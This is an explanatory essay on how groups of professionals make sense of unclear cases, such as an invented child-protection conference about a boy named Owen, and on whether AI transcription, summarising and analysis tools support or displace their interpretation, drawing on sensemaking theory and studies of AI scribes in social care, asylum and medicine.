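# Can AI support sensemaking in collaborative professional decisions without displacing human interpretation?

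## What sensemaking is and how groups do it

Sensemaking is working out what an unclear situation means, well enough to act on it. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, brought the idea into the study of organisations in the late 1960s, and researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto brought the word into computing in 1993. Much professional work depends on sensemaking. Cancer specialists meet in tumour boards to agree on a patient's treatment, hiring committees compare their assessments of candidates, and child-protection workers hold case conferences. In these meetings, people with different training have to agree on what the situation is before they can sensibly choose what to do. They interpret the facts by selecting, ordering and explaining them to show what they mean for the decision. The result is a reading, one account of what the case is about. AI systems now transcribe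 such meetings, summarise the files, ask questions and offer advice. Whether they can help a group interpret a case without taking over the interpreting depends on what that interpreting involves.

### A case conference

In an invented case, four professionals meet to discuss Owen, who is nine. His teacher has marked him absent on seven of the last ten Mondays. On other days he sometimes falls asleep at his desk, and when she asked about a bruise on his arm, he said he had knocked it on the bath. The family doctor saw the same bruise, but Owen's mother told her he had fallen off his bicycle. The doctor also knows that the mother has multiple sclerosis and that since the spring she has injected a drug every Sunday evening that leaves many patients feverish and weak the next day. The social worker has visited once. The flat was clean, the father had moved out in April, and Owen was cooking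 dinner. The police officer has two reports from a neighbour, both about a man shouting late on a Sunday. The officers who went to the flat found the father there. Both parents told them they had quarrelled over money, and the officers made no arrest.

Owen's mother may be neglecting him by not getting him to school. His father may be coming back at weekends and hurting him, with Owen staying at home until the marks fade. Or Owen may be looking after his sick mother, which would explain the missed Mondays, the cooking, the tiredness and perhaps the bruise, if he helps her in and out of the bath. Two of these may be true at once. Working only from their own notes, the teacher would see a truancy problem and the police officer would see a domestic dispute with a child in the flat.

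The four must work out what this is a case of, which is sensemaking, and then decide what to do. The order matters because a sound response to one reading can be a bad response to another. A warning letter about attendance is reasonable if the mother is careless, but cruel if she cannot get out of bed on Mondays.

Weick (2020) separates sensemaking from decision-making in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, writing that sensemaking is "about frames and not decisions". A frame is the explanatory structure, such as a story, a diagnosis or a map, that people use to settle which facts count and how they fit together. His example comes from Scott Snook's study of an accident in April 1994, when two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people. Snook came to think that asking why the pilots decided to fire was the wrong question, because they had little left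 to decide once they had mistaken the helicopters for hostile ones.

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a three-year project for the US Army, found that experienced officers separated understanding a situation from deciding what to do more sharply than novices did. The experts tried to understand the situation first and only then worked out courses of action. The samples were small (the first study compared six experts with six novices). *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026), by contrast, stresses that people's goals and values change as their understanding of a situation changes, so the model in which a group first states a problem and then solves it doesn't hold.

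Both can be right if the distinction is between two questions, what is going on and what to do about it, rather than between two phases of a meeting. The conference might act in order to find out what is going on, for example by sending the social worker round on a Monday morning. The group needs to be able to tell which question a remark answers. "He has to come out of that flat" sounds like a proposal, but it also implies an interpretation involving violence that nobody has yet stated. Any recommendation likewise implies an interpretation, whoever or whatever produces it.

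### What the main accounts make of the case

Weick's account is the most social of the four that researchers draw on most. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes people turning circumstances into a situation that they understand in words and can use as a basis for action. Weick had earlier listed seven properties of this process, which *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) restates for people who work with machine predictions. Sensemaking starts from a person's identity, and it is social, retrospective and ongoing. People partly create the situation they are interpreting, work from a few cues they pick out of it, and settle for a plausible account over an accurate one.

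Most of this appears in Owen's conference. The bruise meant little to the doctor when she saw it, and she treats it as evidence only when she looks back after hearing about the Sundays. The shouting stands out to the police officer more than the cooking does, because of the officer's idea of what police are for. Each of the four also speaks with an audience in mind, perhaps a supervisor or a later inquiry. A mother who expects an official visit tidies the flat, so the visit changes the conditions the visitor came to see. The group will probably stop looking once it has a story good enough to act on.

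Weick also warns that an interpretation can help make itself true. He cites work on intensive care, where doctors who predict that a very premature infant will die may withdraw life support because of that prediction. Similarly, if the conference writes "neglect" in Owen's file, his mother, now under suspicion, might stop answering the door, and the next social worker might record that she does not cooperate.

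This account is persuasive as a description, but it offers less to a group that wants to know whether its plausible story is correct. Weick's remedy is to believe and doubt at the same time. Wildland firefighters post lookouts and keep up communication based on their current understanding of the fire, but they also keep escape routes and safety zones in case they have misjudged it. The conference could similarly arrange help for the mother while making sure that someone talks to Owen alone.

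The computing tradition starts from a more manageable problem. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer questions specific to a task. The paper follows a Xerox team that had to design one general training course on laser printers from the documents of 21 machines. The team first drew up a schema, a form with slots for each printer's properties, and then filled in the forms. Some facts had no slot, or fitted two slots equally well, and Russell and colleagues call these facts residue. To deal with the residue, the team made three major changes to the form before it worked. In the third version, two people could reasonably have described the same printer in different ways, because the form didn't clearly separate subsystems from components.

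The paper adds up the costs of all this. The total is the cost of sensemaking plus the cost of the task it serves, and the sensemaking part has three components:

$$C_{total} = C_{sensemaking} + C_{task}, \qquad C_{sensemaking} = C_{FR} + C_{IE} + C_{FD}$$

Here $C_{FR}$ is the cost of finding a representation, $C_{IE}$ the cost of filling it in, and $C_{FD}$ the cost of finding the data. In the printer project, extracting and encoding data took over 75% of the time. Yet Russell and colleagues caution that faster retrieval alone may help very little, because the choice of representation changes the cost of every later step.

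Owen's conference shows why. Suppose the chair's form has boxes for health, schooling, home and offences. The injection goes under health, the absences under schooling and the shouting under offences, and every box looks mildly worrying. The form has no place for the days of the week, so they become residue. If someone draws a timeline instead, the group can see within a minute that the Sunday injections, the Sunday shouting and the missing Mondays line up, and can start to argue about why. The comparison with printers is limited, because people, unlike printers, may change their behaviour when someone fills in a form about them. The Xerox groups also had five months for their data, while a case conference may have an hour.

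Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, later described how intelligence analysts turn a mass of sources into a briefing. Their model has two loops, one for foraging and one for sensemaking. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for and filters sources, keeps whatever might matter in a "shoebox" and copies the useful pieces into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges the evidence in a schema, builds hypotheses on it and presents the resulting story to someone else. She can also work backwards, returning to the evidence or looking for more sources when she doubts a hypothesis. *Inkitiate* (2026), a study of AI assistance in a workspace for handwritten notes, still draws on this model.

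The model fits a social worker preparing the case the night before better than it fits the meeting, where the four people around the table are at different stages. The police officer may arrive with a finished story, and the teacher with information not yet organized into one. If the meeting begins with the officer's story, the teacher's information comes out only as support for it or as an interruption.

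The fourth account, data-frame theory, directly addresses that problem. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it from field studies of people such as firefighters, nurses and naval officers. It holds that facts and frames shape each other, and neither comes first. People notice one or two striking facts, which serve as anchors and suggest a frame. The frame then guides what they look for, what they dismiss as noise and how they understand the rest. On this view, what counts as a fact in the case already depends on a frame, so there are no raw data to collect.

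Sieck and colleagues describe six moves that people make with frames, in no fixed order. The police officer, anchored on the shouting, can *elaborate* the violence frame by asking whether Owen has had other marks. The two stories about the bruise give her a reason to *question* the frame, or at least to ask who is covering for whom. She can also *preserve* it by dismissing the conflict on the grounds that children say all sorts of things. The group can *compare* the violence and caring frames by looking for a fact that would distinguish them, such as whether Owen also missed Mondays before the injections began. If no frame fits the facts, they can *seek* a new one. When they *reframe*, they interpret old facts differently. For example, they had taken the clean flat as evidence against neglect, but now they ask who cleans it.

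In one experiment from the project that bears closely on conferences of this kind, participants read about Serb college students in Kosovo whom US forces had been escorting to college by bus. As the army cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to none, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Most participants saw that the drop was the central problem, but far fewer asked who was deciding that the students should stay at home. Half of the experts and 23% of those with field experience asked this, compared with 9% of trained novices and 5% of laypeople. In the real incident, the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, which only three participants guessed. Experience therefore helped participants ask a better question far more often than it helped them find the answer. The project also found that experts and novices made sense of situations in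 broadly the same way, though experts had more frames to draw on and knew more about how things in their field connect. Experts also tended to be more confident, even where the evidence conflicted, which is a reason not to treat the most confident person in a meeting as the best guide.

Data-frame theory has attracted people who build decision support, and Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, turn it into a small formal model. An extraction function turns raw information $I_t$ into evidence $E_t$. A retrieval function picks a set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}_t$ that the evidence suggests. A scoring function $s(E_t, H)$ then rates from 0 to 1 how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. If the best score stays below a threshold $\delta$, the process goes round again with more evidence, more hypotheses or both, and it ends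 when

$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}_t} s(E_t, H) \geq \delta.$$

Zheng and colleagues use the model to design evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of one recommendation. Their prototype is for skin cancer, where clinicians broadly agree on which features of a lesion matter. In Owen's case, the professionals would not agree on which facts matter, and the formula does not fully represent how they would select them. Its extraction step takes only raw information as input, so half of the theory, that people's frames guide which facts they pick out, enters only indirectly, when a user intervenes or a later round begins. Setting the threshold also requires a judgement that the formula does not show, since a police officer and a doctor may want very different amounts of evidence before they call something violence.

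### What makes sensemaking collective

A group that makes sense of a case together does more than four people who each go through all of this privately and then vote. Comes points to a common way of dividing group problem-solving into collective memory, attention and reasoning. Three older ideas from psychology explain what these require.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how speakers build it turn by turn, with nods, paraphrases and questions, until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Professionals from different agencies often have less of it than they think. When a social worker says that a family is "known to us", she may mean one visit and a thin file, while a police officer may take her to mean a history of offences. Neither will notice the misunderstanding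 unless someone asks what she means, which can seem almost too simple a question to ask.

Shared mental models are expectations that team members have in common about how the task works and what each of them will do. They let a surgical team work with little talking. In the conference, the lack of a shared model causes problems later. The teacher believes raising a concern leads to a visit within days, while the social worker knows it leads to a waiting list, and each leaves the room expecting the other to act.

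The third requirement is knowing who knows what. In what the psychologist Daniel Wegner called a transactive memory, group members remember different things and also remember whom to ask. The doctor has no reason to mention a Sunday injection at a meeting about school attendance. She will mention it if she has heard about the Mondays, or if someone knows that she treats the mother and asks. Psychologists use the term hidden profile for a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

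Groups make sense of a situation with visible objects, such as diagrams, as well as with words. In *Collaborative sense making*, Baber et al. (2015) studied teams working through an intelligence exercise. They suggest that drawing link diagrams makes frames visible to others and may change how a team reasons during the exercise. The change was clearer among military intelligence officers, who also spent longer refining their diagrams, so skill with diagrams may partly explain it. Rank and standing matter too, although Schildt notes that the effects of power on sensemaking remain poorly understood. If a police officer states the violence reading, a teacher who doubts it may well drop the doubt, and the minutes will record a consensus.

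### Shared understanding without full agreement

The minutes of a meeting can record a consensus among people who don't understand one another. Suppose all four accept the sentence "Owen is at risk". The police officer means at risk from his father, the teacher means of falling behind, and the doctor means of exhaustion. The father then offers to have Owen stay with him on Sunday nights so that the mother can rest. The doctor and the teacher think this is an excellent idea, although it would put Owen in the care of the person the police officer considers a danger to him.

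Suppose instead that the doctor thinks caring explains nearly everything, while the police officer still suspects violence. Each can say what the other believes and what would change the other's mind. They agree on a home carer for Monday mornings and a conversation with Owen on his own before anyone changes where he sleeps. This group has a shared understanding because its members' interpretations agree enough for them to act together, and each member knows roughly where they differ.

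Weick uses the word "equivalent" to allow for differences in interpretation. People who act together need not have identical experiences or interpretations, only ones that overlap enough to coordinate what they do. Leaving the differences vague can be useful, since a loose phrase can hold a quarrelsome group together long enough to get help to a family. But this works only while events stay within what everyone expected, which they seldom do for families in difficulty. A practical check is to have each member separately write down what the case is about and, more revealingly, what the others think it is about.

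### Where language models come in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces and analyses language. It is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then trained further to follow instructions. The same model can therefore do many jobs around a meeting, such as tidying a transcript into minutes, condensing a long file, listing questions that nobody has asked, or suggesting an interpretation of the case. Some systems work on the shared materials instead. *Inkitiate* describes tools that turn a model's answers into diagrams of linked ideas, and others that tie the layout of papers and notes on a screen to a text that the user can edit. Comes argues that systems which filter information, set priorities and suggest actions inevitably become participants in sensemaking, because they affect what people notice and treat as relevant. Her argument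 rests on theory and a review of 101 articles on human-centred AI, and she did not measure the effect in meetings. The effect is still what one would expect on the data-frame account, because choosing the facts partly determines the frame.

An early experiment shows what an analysis can miss. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its analysis with earlier work by untrained crowd workers. The crowd had captured 17 key facts in full, but only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When asked for hypotheses straight away, GPT-4 covered 10 of the 15, six of them fully, but only six facts, none in full. When the researchers led it through steps like Pirolli and Card's, it covered nine facts and three hypotheses.

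Those scores are no guide to the models of late 2026. A more lasting observation is that GPT-4 tended to merge the steps, extracting facts while still selecting documents and forming hypotheses while still extracting facts. When a person skips from the files to a story, colleagues can at least ask her how she got there. If the four professionals instead receive a model's summary that begins "Owen appears to be caring for his mother", they have a hypothesis without the shoebox or the evidence file behind it, and the police officer cannot tell whether the model took her two Sunday reports into account or left them out.

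## Where interpretation begins when an AI transcribes, summarises or sorts

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, calls his department's AI transcription tool, Magic Notes, "a Dictaphone and a typist". His staff record a conversation on a phone, and the tool writes it up. Morgan gives the usual defence of an AI that only takes notes, which is that the social worker still does the interpreting. He reasons that the council gathers no new data this way and doesn't ask the tool to analyse or group anything.

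At a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Morgan also explained how the tool produces a record. The user picks a template. The one for general meetings keeps the weather and the football score, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. For case notes, the council gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good ones, and the tool works from these when it selects material from a transcript. The same selection applies to a remark about who was in the flat on a Sunday, and leaving that out goes beyond transcription.

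Products described as "transcription" tools vary widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, a project page on AI in social care, lists tools that turn speech into text, tools that add summaries or recommendations, and tools that write documents already formatted for official systems. Morgan's comparison may hold only for the first kind.

### From a remark to a recommendation

Suppose the social worker in Owen's case conference describes her visit. "He was doing pasta when I got there," she says. "I asked if he always cooks and he said, 'Not when Dad's here.' Then he looked at his mum and went quiet. I don't know, something about it bothered me." The doctor says that some days the mother can't stand at a cooker. The police officer says, "Hang on, when Dad's here? He moved out in April."

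An AI could turn this half-minute into any of six things.

| Step | What the AI might write | What it selects, drops or renames |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every word, with the speakers' names | Selects words; drops tone, glances and the length of a silence |
| Extract | "I asked if he always cooks and he said, 'Not when Dad's here.'" | Selects one exact sentence; drops the look, the unease and both replies |
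| Summary | "Owen sometimes prepares meals. His father still visits." | Renames "doing pasta" and "when Dad's here"; drops the officer's question |
| Theme | "Caring responsibilities: cooking, tiredness, missed Mondays" | Selects facts from several speakers and puts them together; drops the father |
| Hypothesis | "Owen is looking after his mother while she is ill." | Renames a group of facts as a cause; drops whatever fits another story |
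| Recommendation | "Refer Owen to a service for young carers." | Selects one response; drops the hypothesis and the reasons for it |

Even the transcript involves some choice. Speech recognition that turned "not when Dad's here" into "now, when Dad's here" would reverse what the boy said. The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* describes software that replaced Boorloo, the Noongar name for Perth, with a more familiar word because its dictionary came mostly from mainstream English. The article quotes the linguist Mary Bucholtz's remark that "all transcripts take sides". They usually favour people who speak the standard language. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute who also spoke at the CELCIS webinar, mentioned evidence that the tools can do worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't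 English. These are errors in recognising words, though, and anyone who was in the room can correct them.

The summary is harder to correct because it contains no obvious mistake. Owen may have meant that his father still comes round, or he may equally have been talking, as children do, about how things were before April. The police officer noticed the ambiguity and asked about it, but "His father still visits" presents one answer to her question as fact. If she later reads only the summary, she has no reason to object, since it agrees with what she suspects. The doctor may also accept it, taking it to mean that the father helps out. The sentence is less obviously open to dispute than a hypothesis because it looks like part of the minutes.

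The order of the steps is only rough. A single exact quotation, chosen to support a story, can steer a group more than a loose summary that keeps everything. The tools also don't necessarily take the steps in order. A template with fixed headings sorts the conversation into themes before anyone has read a summary, and the officer's question may not fit under any of them. The input may also already contain an interpretation. Bruff's interviewees included social workers who talked to the tool in the car after a visit, usually because a family didn't want a recording. The AI then condenses the social worker's account of the family.

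Medicine has a similar debate about "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A 2026 article, as described by Durham University, calls them "narrative technologies". It draws on the medical humanities to argue that a scribe works more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because it selects, filters and reformulates. That seems too strong for a bare transcript but about right for a structured note, which joins the patient's long-term record and affects how the next doctor sees the patient.

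### Long discussions in groups with a history

Someone who joins a months-long dispute depends on a summary far more than people who attended a meeting depend on its minutes, because the newcomer has no memory of events to check it against. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) take up this problem in *How Much Can AI Understand?* for groups with a shared history and their own norms, hierarchies and relationships. For example, everyone in a project team may know that an argument comes from an important stakeholder the team tends to defer to. A summary of the arguments alone would leave that out, and a newcomer would need a senior colleague to explain it quietly.

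The August 2026 paper draws on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors. Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide through discussion what an article should include, guided by extensive written policy and many unwritten customs. In the first study, published in October 2025 as *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald looked at how editors read discussions without AI help. They were interested in disputes that break no rule, so no moderator steps in, and that repeat the same arguments until one side gives up. For the second study, they built a web prototype with LLM features and examined how editors used it and what the editors were thinking as they worked.

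The editors drew on six kinds of information. Three appear in the discussion itself: the arguments, the community norms people cite, and the participants. The context of a norm (how members understand it and have applied it before) and the context of a person (experience, role, relationships) come from the wider community. The sixth is knowledge of the topic, which comes from outside the community. Owen's conference would need all six. An officer who says "He moved out in April" may be checking a date, but the remark means something different if her colleagues know she once believed a father had left when he hadn't.

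The researchers built a model from this. The human part follows Pirolli and Card's model of intelligence analysis. The system works only on the early stages, where it *extracts* pieces of information, *prioritises* them, *connects* them to each other and *presents* the result. Prioritising and connecting can repeat, because a new connection may change how important something looks. People still build the case and tell the story.

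Cho and colleagues define interpretive work as "how much the system modifies raw data" according to what matters for the final interpretation. Each of the system's features can do more or less of it. A summary that condenses lightly does little, while one that keeps only the points the system has ranked as important does a lot. The more of this work the system does, they argue, the less users have to do and the more they have to trust its judgement of what matters.

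They also distinguish interpretive work from interpretation, the meaning people finally arrive at, and say their system does only the interpretive work. This distinction is useful to a designer, but it protects human interpretation less than it seems to, because selecting and ordering facts by importance is a large part of interpreting them. Someone who receives four connected facts under a heading can still build the case herself, but those facts may support only one case.

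Two of the risks they describe apply directly to case conferences. The first is that a system may give most weight to the contributions it can process most easily, whatever their importance. The officer's remark is a clear statement with a date, while the social worker's "I don't know, something about it bothered me" is barely a statement, so a system that picks out clear points would tend to favour the officer. The second risk is false consensus. A summary of the main points can leave out a minority view and make the group seem more united than it was, and the disagreement may resurface later.

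*How Much Can AI Understand?* provides thin evidence because it is a position paper that gives no participant numbers and doesn't measure whether editors understood a discussion better or worse when the system did more of the work. The six kinds of information are its best-grounded result, and the trade-off is plausible but untested. Cho and colleagues propose linking every summary to the original text and adding a reason for each selection. These safeguards suit Wikipedia better than a meeting, because Wikipedia keeps the whole discussion in writing. Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete the transcripts within 90 days, after which nobody can trace a sentence in Owen's file back to what people said.

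### What social workers found in their records

*Scribe and prejudice?* is the fullest account of these tools in professional use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published it in February 2026. It covers 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Bruff reports 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with managers and technical experts.

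Most interviewees liked the tools a great deal. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one as saying "It just changed everything for me" and reports that another could see four times as many people in a month. Several said they listened better in meetings because they no longer had to write. That also matters for interpretation, because a social worker looking at her laptop won't see a boy glance at his mother.

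The same people described errors. In the best-known case, a tool's write-up indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had not mentioned any. The social worker caught the error before it went into the case notes. Others found wrong names or "gibberish". In one kind of record, details about the weather or a pet took up space that should have gone to a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One social worker called the language her tool used for children in her care "horrific", and several found the write-ups formal, academic and less centred on the person.

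Most of these errors fit the scale: the pets are a failure of selection and the language a failure of renaming. The suicidal thoughts are neither, because the tool added something nobody had said. Such an addition is dangerous, but someone who was there and reads the note can catch it fairly easily. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the text draws attention to it. Slanted wording may be the hardest, since a checker who reads one note at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them. Imogen Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article with the same title as her Institute's study, suggests that a social worker who would spot a plain mistake might miss a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. People who already struggle to make themselves heard may lose most from this. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026)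 reports similar worries that patients' own stories may be left out of medical notes.

The accuracy of the record then depends on checking, which the interviewees did in very different ways. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the draft into the council's system. Others checked line by line and took so long that they saved no time. No one admitted to leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues'. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or they may miss errors in their own notes that they notice in other people's. Either way, some of the time a tool saves could be spent on checking, but managers want to use it for other work. One wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

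The people described in the records also care whether someone checks the AI's work. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, told the CELCIS audience about an experiment in which his group randomly gave carers in England one of three descriptions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the third version much lower on nearly every measure. They rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the process gathered enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on whether the process treated someone as a person and not just a case. These ratings are reactions to a described scenario and don't measure whether anyone's record was accurate.

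Human notes are selective too. Morgan says his case recordings were very detailed when he was newly qualified and got shorter as he gained experience and had less time. He believes his staff's records are now fuller than before. Parker accepts that a tool, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. *Scribe and prejudice?* is an interview study that did not compare the two kinds of record, so it can't show which is better. Bruff adds that it is hard to say how often the errors occur, because councils evaluate the tools mostly for efficiency and much less for the quality of the records.

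A tired social worker who writes a poor note has still chosen what to put in it, so she can usually tell a colleague what she left out and why. If she instead approves an AI's draft in two minutes, she may not know that anything is missing. This difference would remain even if the two kinds of note had equal error rates. Whether the AI's interpretation has then displaced hers, so that her own evidence and reasons no longer shape the result, depends on how much of the visit she still remembers when the conference meets.

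### Counts from asylum, medicine and the courts

A few organisations have counted or tested errors, though mostly outside social work. The nearest thing to a failure rate comes from the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in Britain, which since April 2026 has used an LLM to summarise asylum interviews for the officials making the decisions. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), based on documents obtained by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office checked 203 of the summaries and 45 (22%) failed. The ministry hasn't published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical failure was a wrong date or a summary that left out the event the claim rested on. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model", but the Open Rights Group says the tool is built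 on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. If so, a current model might well do better.

The procedure is more troubling than the number, because asylum seekers can correct the interview transcript but never see the summary, which is what the official reads. The person best able to notice an error therefore checks only the transcript, where the AI has interpreted less than in the summary.

In Canada, Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes that the provincial government had recommended to doctors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the scribes produced notes that were incorrect, incomplete or invented. The tests used only two simulated consultations, so they show that such errors happen but not how often, and the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) reports that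 a government official disputed how serious they were. In England, Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that the patients' body Healthwatch England found both kinds of mistake. A wrong drug name is a transcription error, at the bottom of the scale, but it could still mislead everyone who later reads the record. In Owen's case, the wrong drug in the record for a Sunday evening might remove the whole explanation for the Mondays.

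Lawyers have begun to worry about what happens when such records reach a court. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools*, reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is affecting the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice. The rules also differ between the agencies that meet in a case conference. Bruff found that some local authorities had banned the tools in statutory work, and that some police forces, doubting the tools' accuracy, had banned them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Owen's social worker and police officer might therefore disagree about whether the AI may record the meeting.

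### Whether an AI settles things too early

In the invented example, every step after the transcript drops the social worker's last sentence, "something about it bothered me". A human minute-taker would probably drop it too. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, offer a reason to keep it. They argue that when people work through a mass of information, their understanding moves slowly from vague to clear and is vague for most of the way. Earlier research on people analysing crimes together found that someone who receives a colleague's insight too soon may fix on it without examining how good it is. Cheng and Houben think an AI can have the same effect. An LLM will accept half-formed sentences, so people don't have to fill in a table before they know what they think. But it then tends to rework the material into a clear statement, and in doing so it can introduce a hypothesis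 that no person had.

They give the example of detectives whose evidence has a gap. The AI fills the gap with assumptions to link the clues, then presents the chain as a diagram with confidently worded captions, and the detectives begin to relate the clues in the same way. They still discuss the case with each other afterwards, but they are discussing links that the AI supplied.

In Owen's conference, the AI might show a running summary on a screen. A few seconds after the social worker speaks, it reads "Concern raised about father's contact with Owen." This is clear and plausible, so she may accept it as what she meant. With another minute to think, she might have realised that she was bothered by how Owen checked his mother's face after he answered. Mother and son could have been hiding the father's visits, or they could have been hiding how much Owen does for her because they feared that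 someone would take him away. The social worker's vague sentence allowed for both explanations, but the summary leaves out the second.

Cheng and Houben suggest why people might go along with this. Some prefer an algorithm's answer to another person's or their own, many come to rely on a tool that gave them good results early on, and a system that talks like a person can persuade people as a person would. But Cheng and Houben also infer from the research that people lean towards algorithms when little is at stake, as in predicting which songs will be popular, and away from them when a bad decision would do harm, as in university admissions. If so, the first reason should apply less to professionals in a case conference than to someone planning a holiday. The paper reports no experiment, so how often an early AI summary stops people from reaching a better idea remains unknown.

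An essay from King's College London supports the opposite view, that talking to an LLM can help a professional work out what is bothering her. It describes the true case of a family doctor, whom it calls Emily, who has a nagging feeling on her way home that she overlooked something in a difficult consultation. Her colleagues are overwhelmed with their own cases, so she talks it through with ChatGPT. In the conversation she identifies the intuitions behind her unease, and she feels more confident about what to do. The essay attributes this to the way the system expressed uncertainty, which left her room to reflect. It proposes that designers deliberately build in such expressions of uncertainty, for instance with "humility markers" that invite further thought, and that professional groups be able to adjust these settings themselves.

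Emily's story answers part of the objection. Colleagues can't discuss an unease in a meeting, or test it, until someone puts it into words. But this is one anecdote, and feeling more confident is a poor measure of success. It is unclear from the essay whether Emily had overlooked something, or whether the words she settled on described her original feeling or a tidier worry that ChatGPT had offered. She spoke to the AI because her colleagues were busy, and one of them might have known the patient.

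The two positions are closer than they look, because the essay also objects to systems that require people to put every intuition into words. The main difference between Emily's conversation and the running summary is who begins and who finds the words. Emily started the conversation about a doubt she already recognised as her own. The summary would put a doubt into words for someone who was still working it out. If an AI asked the social worker that evening what Owen did just before he went quiet, she might bring a new observation to the next meeting. She would instead bring a conclusion if it told her that she was probably worried about the father, and she might sincerely believe she had reached it on her own.

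Morgan says that his tool can already pull a speaker's exact words out of a transcript on request, so the minutes could at least quote her sentence, "something about it bothered me", unchanged and under her name. Someone in the meeting would still have to ask her what bothered her.

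## What it means to displace a group's interpretation

Suppose Owen's conference starts with a page from an AI that has read all four agencies' files. According to the page, Owen is tired and has missed Mondays because he is looking after his sick mother. The four professionals find this convincing and spend the hour discussing which young carers' service has a free place. The police officer never asks what Owen meant by "when Dad's here".

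The AI has displaced the group's interpretation if its reading replaced one the group would otherwise have formed, and the members' own evidence and reasons no longer shape the result. This can happen whether or not the AI's reading is correct. Owen may well be caring for his mother, but nobody was going to ask the officer what she knew, so the conference would have reached the same conclusion even if she had known something much worse about the father.

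AI help can often change a group's mind without displacing the group's own interpretation. If an AI asks whether Owen also missed Mondays before the spring, and the teacher checks the register and drops her truancy theory, the AI has influenced her, but she changed her mind because of what she found in the register. An observer who only counts changed minds can't distinguish this from displacement. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants who prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with an AI moved their score on a seven-point opinion scale, compared with 23.0% of those who did a static version of the exercise and 17.4% of a control group. The paper acknowledges that such shifts could come from people weighing other perspectives or from the AI steering them.

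People who delegate a decision to a model give up their own interpretation, but they choose to do so. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) treats delegation as a separate workflow from advice. It gives the example of online moderation, where a model handles obviously prohibited posts and passes the ambiguous ones to people. The moderators know which posts they have handed over and can take them back. Owen's four professionals didn't choose to delegate, and they would probably tell an inquiry that they had interpreted the case themselves.

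Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is one cause of displacement, but haste or a rigid template can also cause it. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, whereas displacement can occur even when the AI is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single instances of over-reliance from over-dependence, a lasting habit of letting the system judge in one's place, which can erode skill. Displacement can happen in a single afternoon, without any loss of skill.

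### What the standard measures count

The usual measure of over-reliance is a share of the cases in which the AI is wrong:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong-advice cases in which people follow the AI}}{\text{all wrong-advice cases}}$$

This counts a person as over-reliant even if she would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people record a first answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on there. Two measures remain:

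$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\sum_i CAIR_i}{\sum_i CA_i}, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\sum_i CSR_i}{\sum_i IA_i}$$

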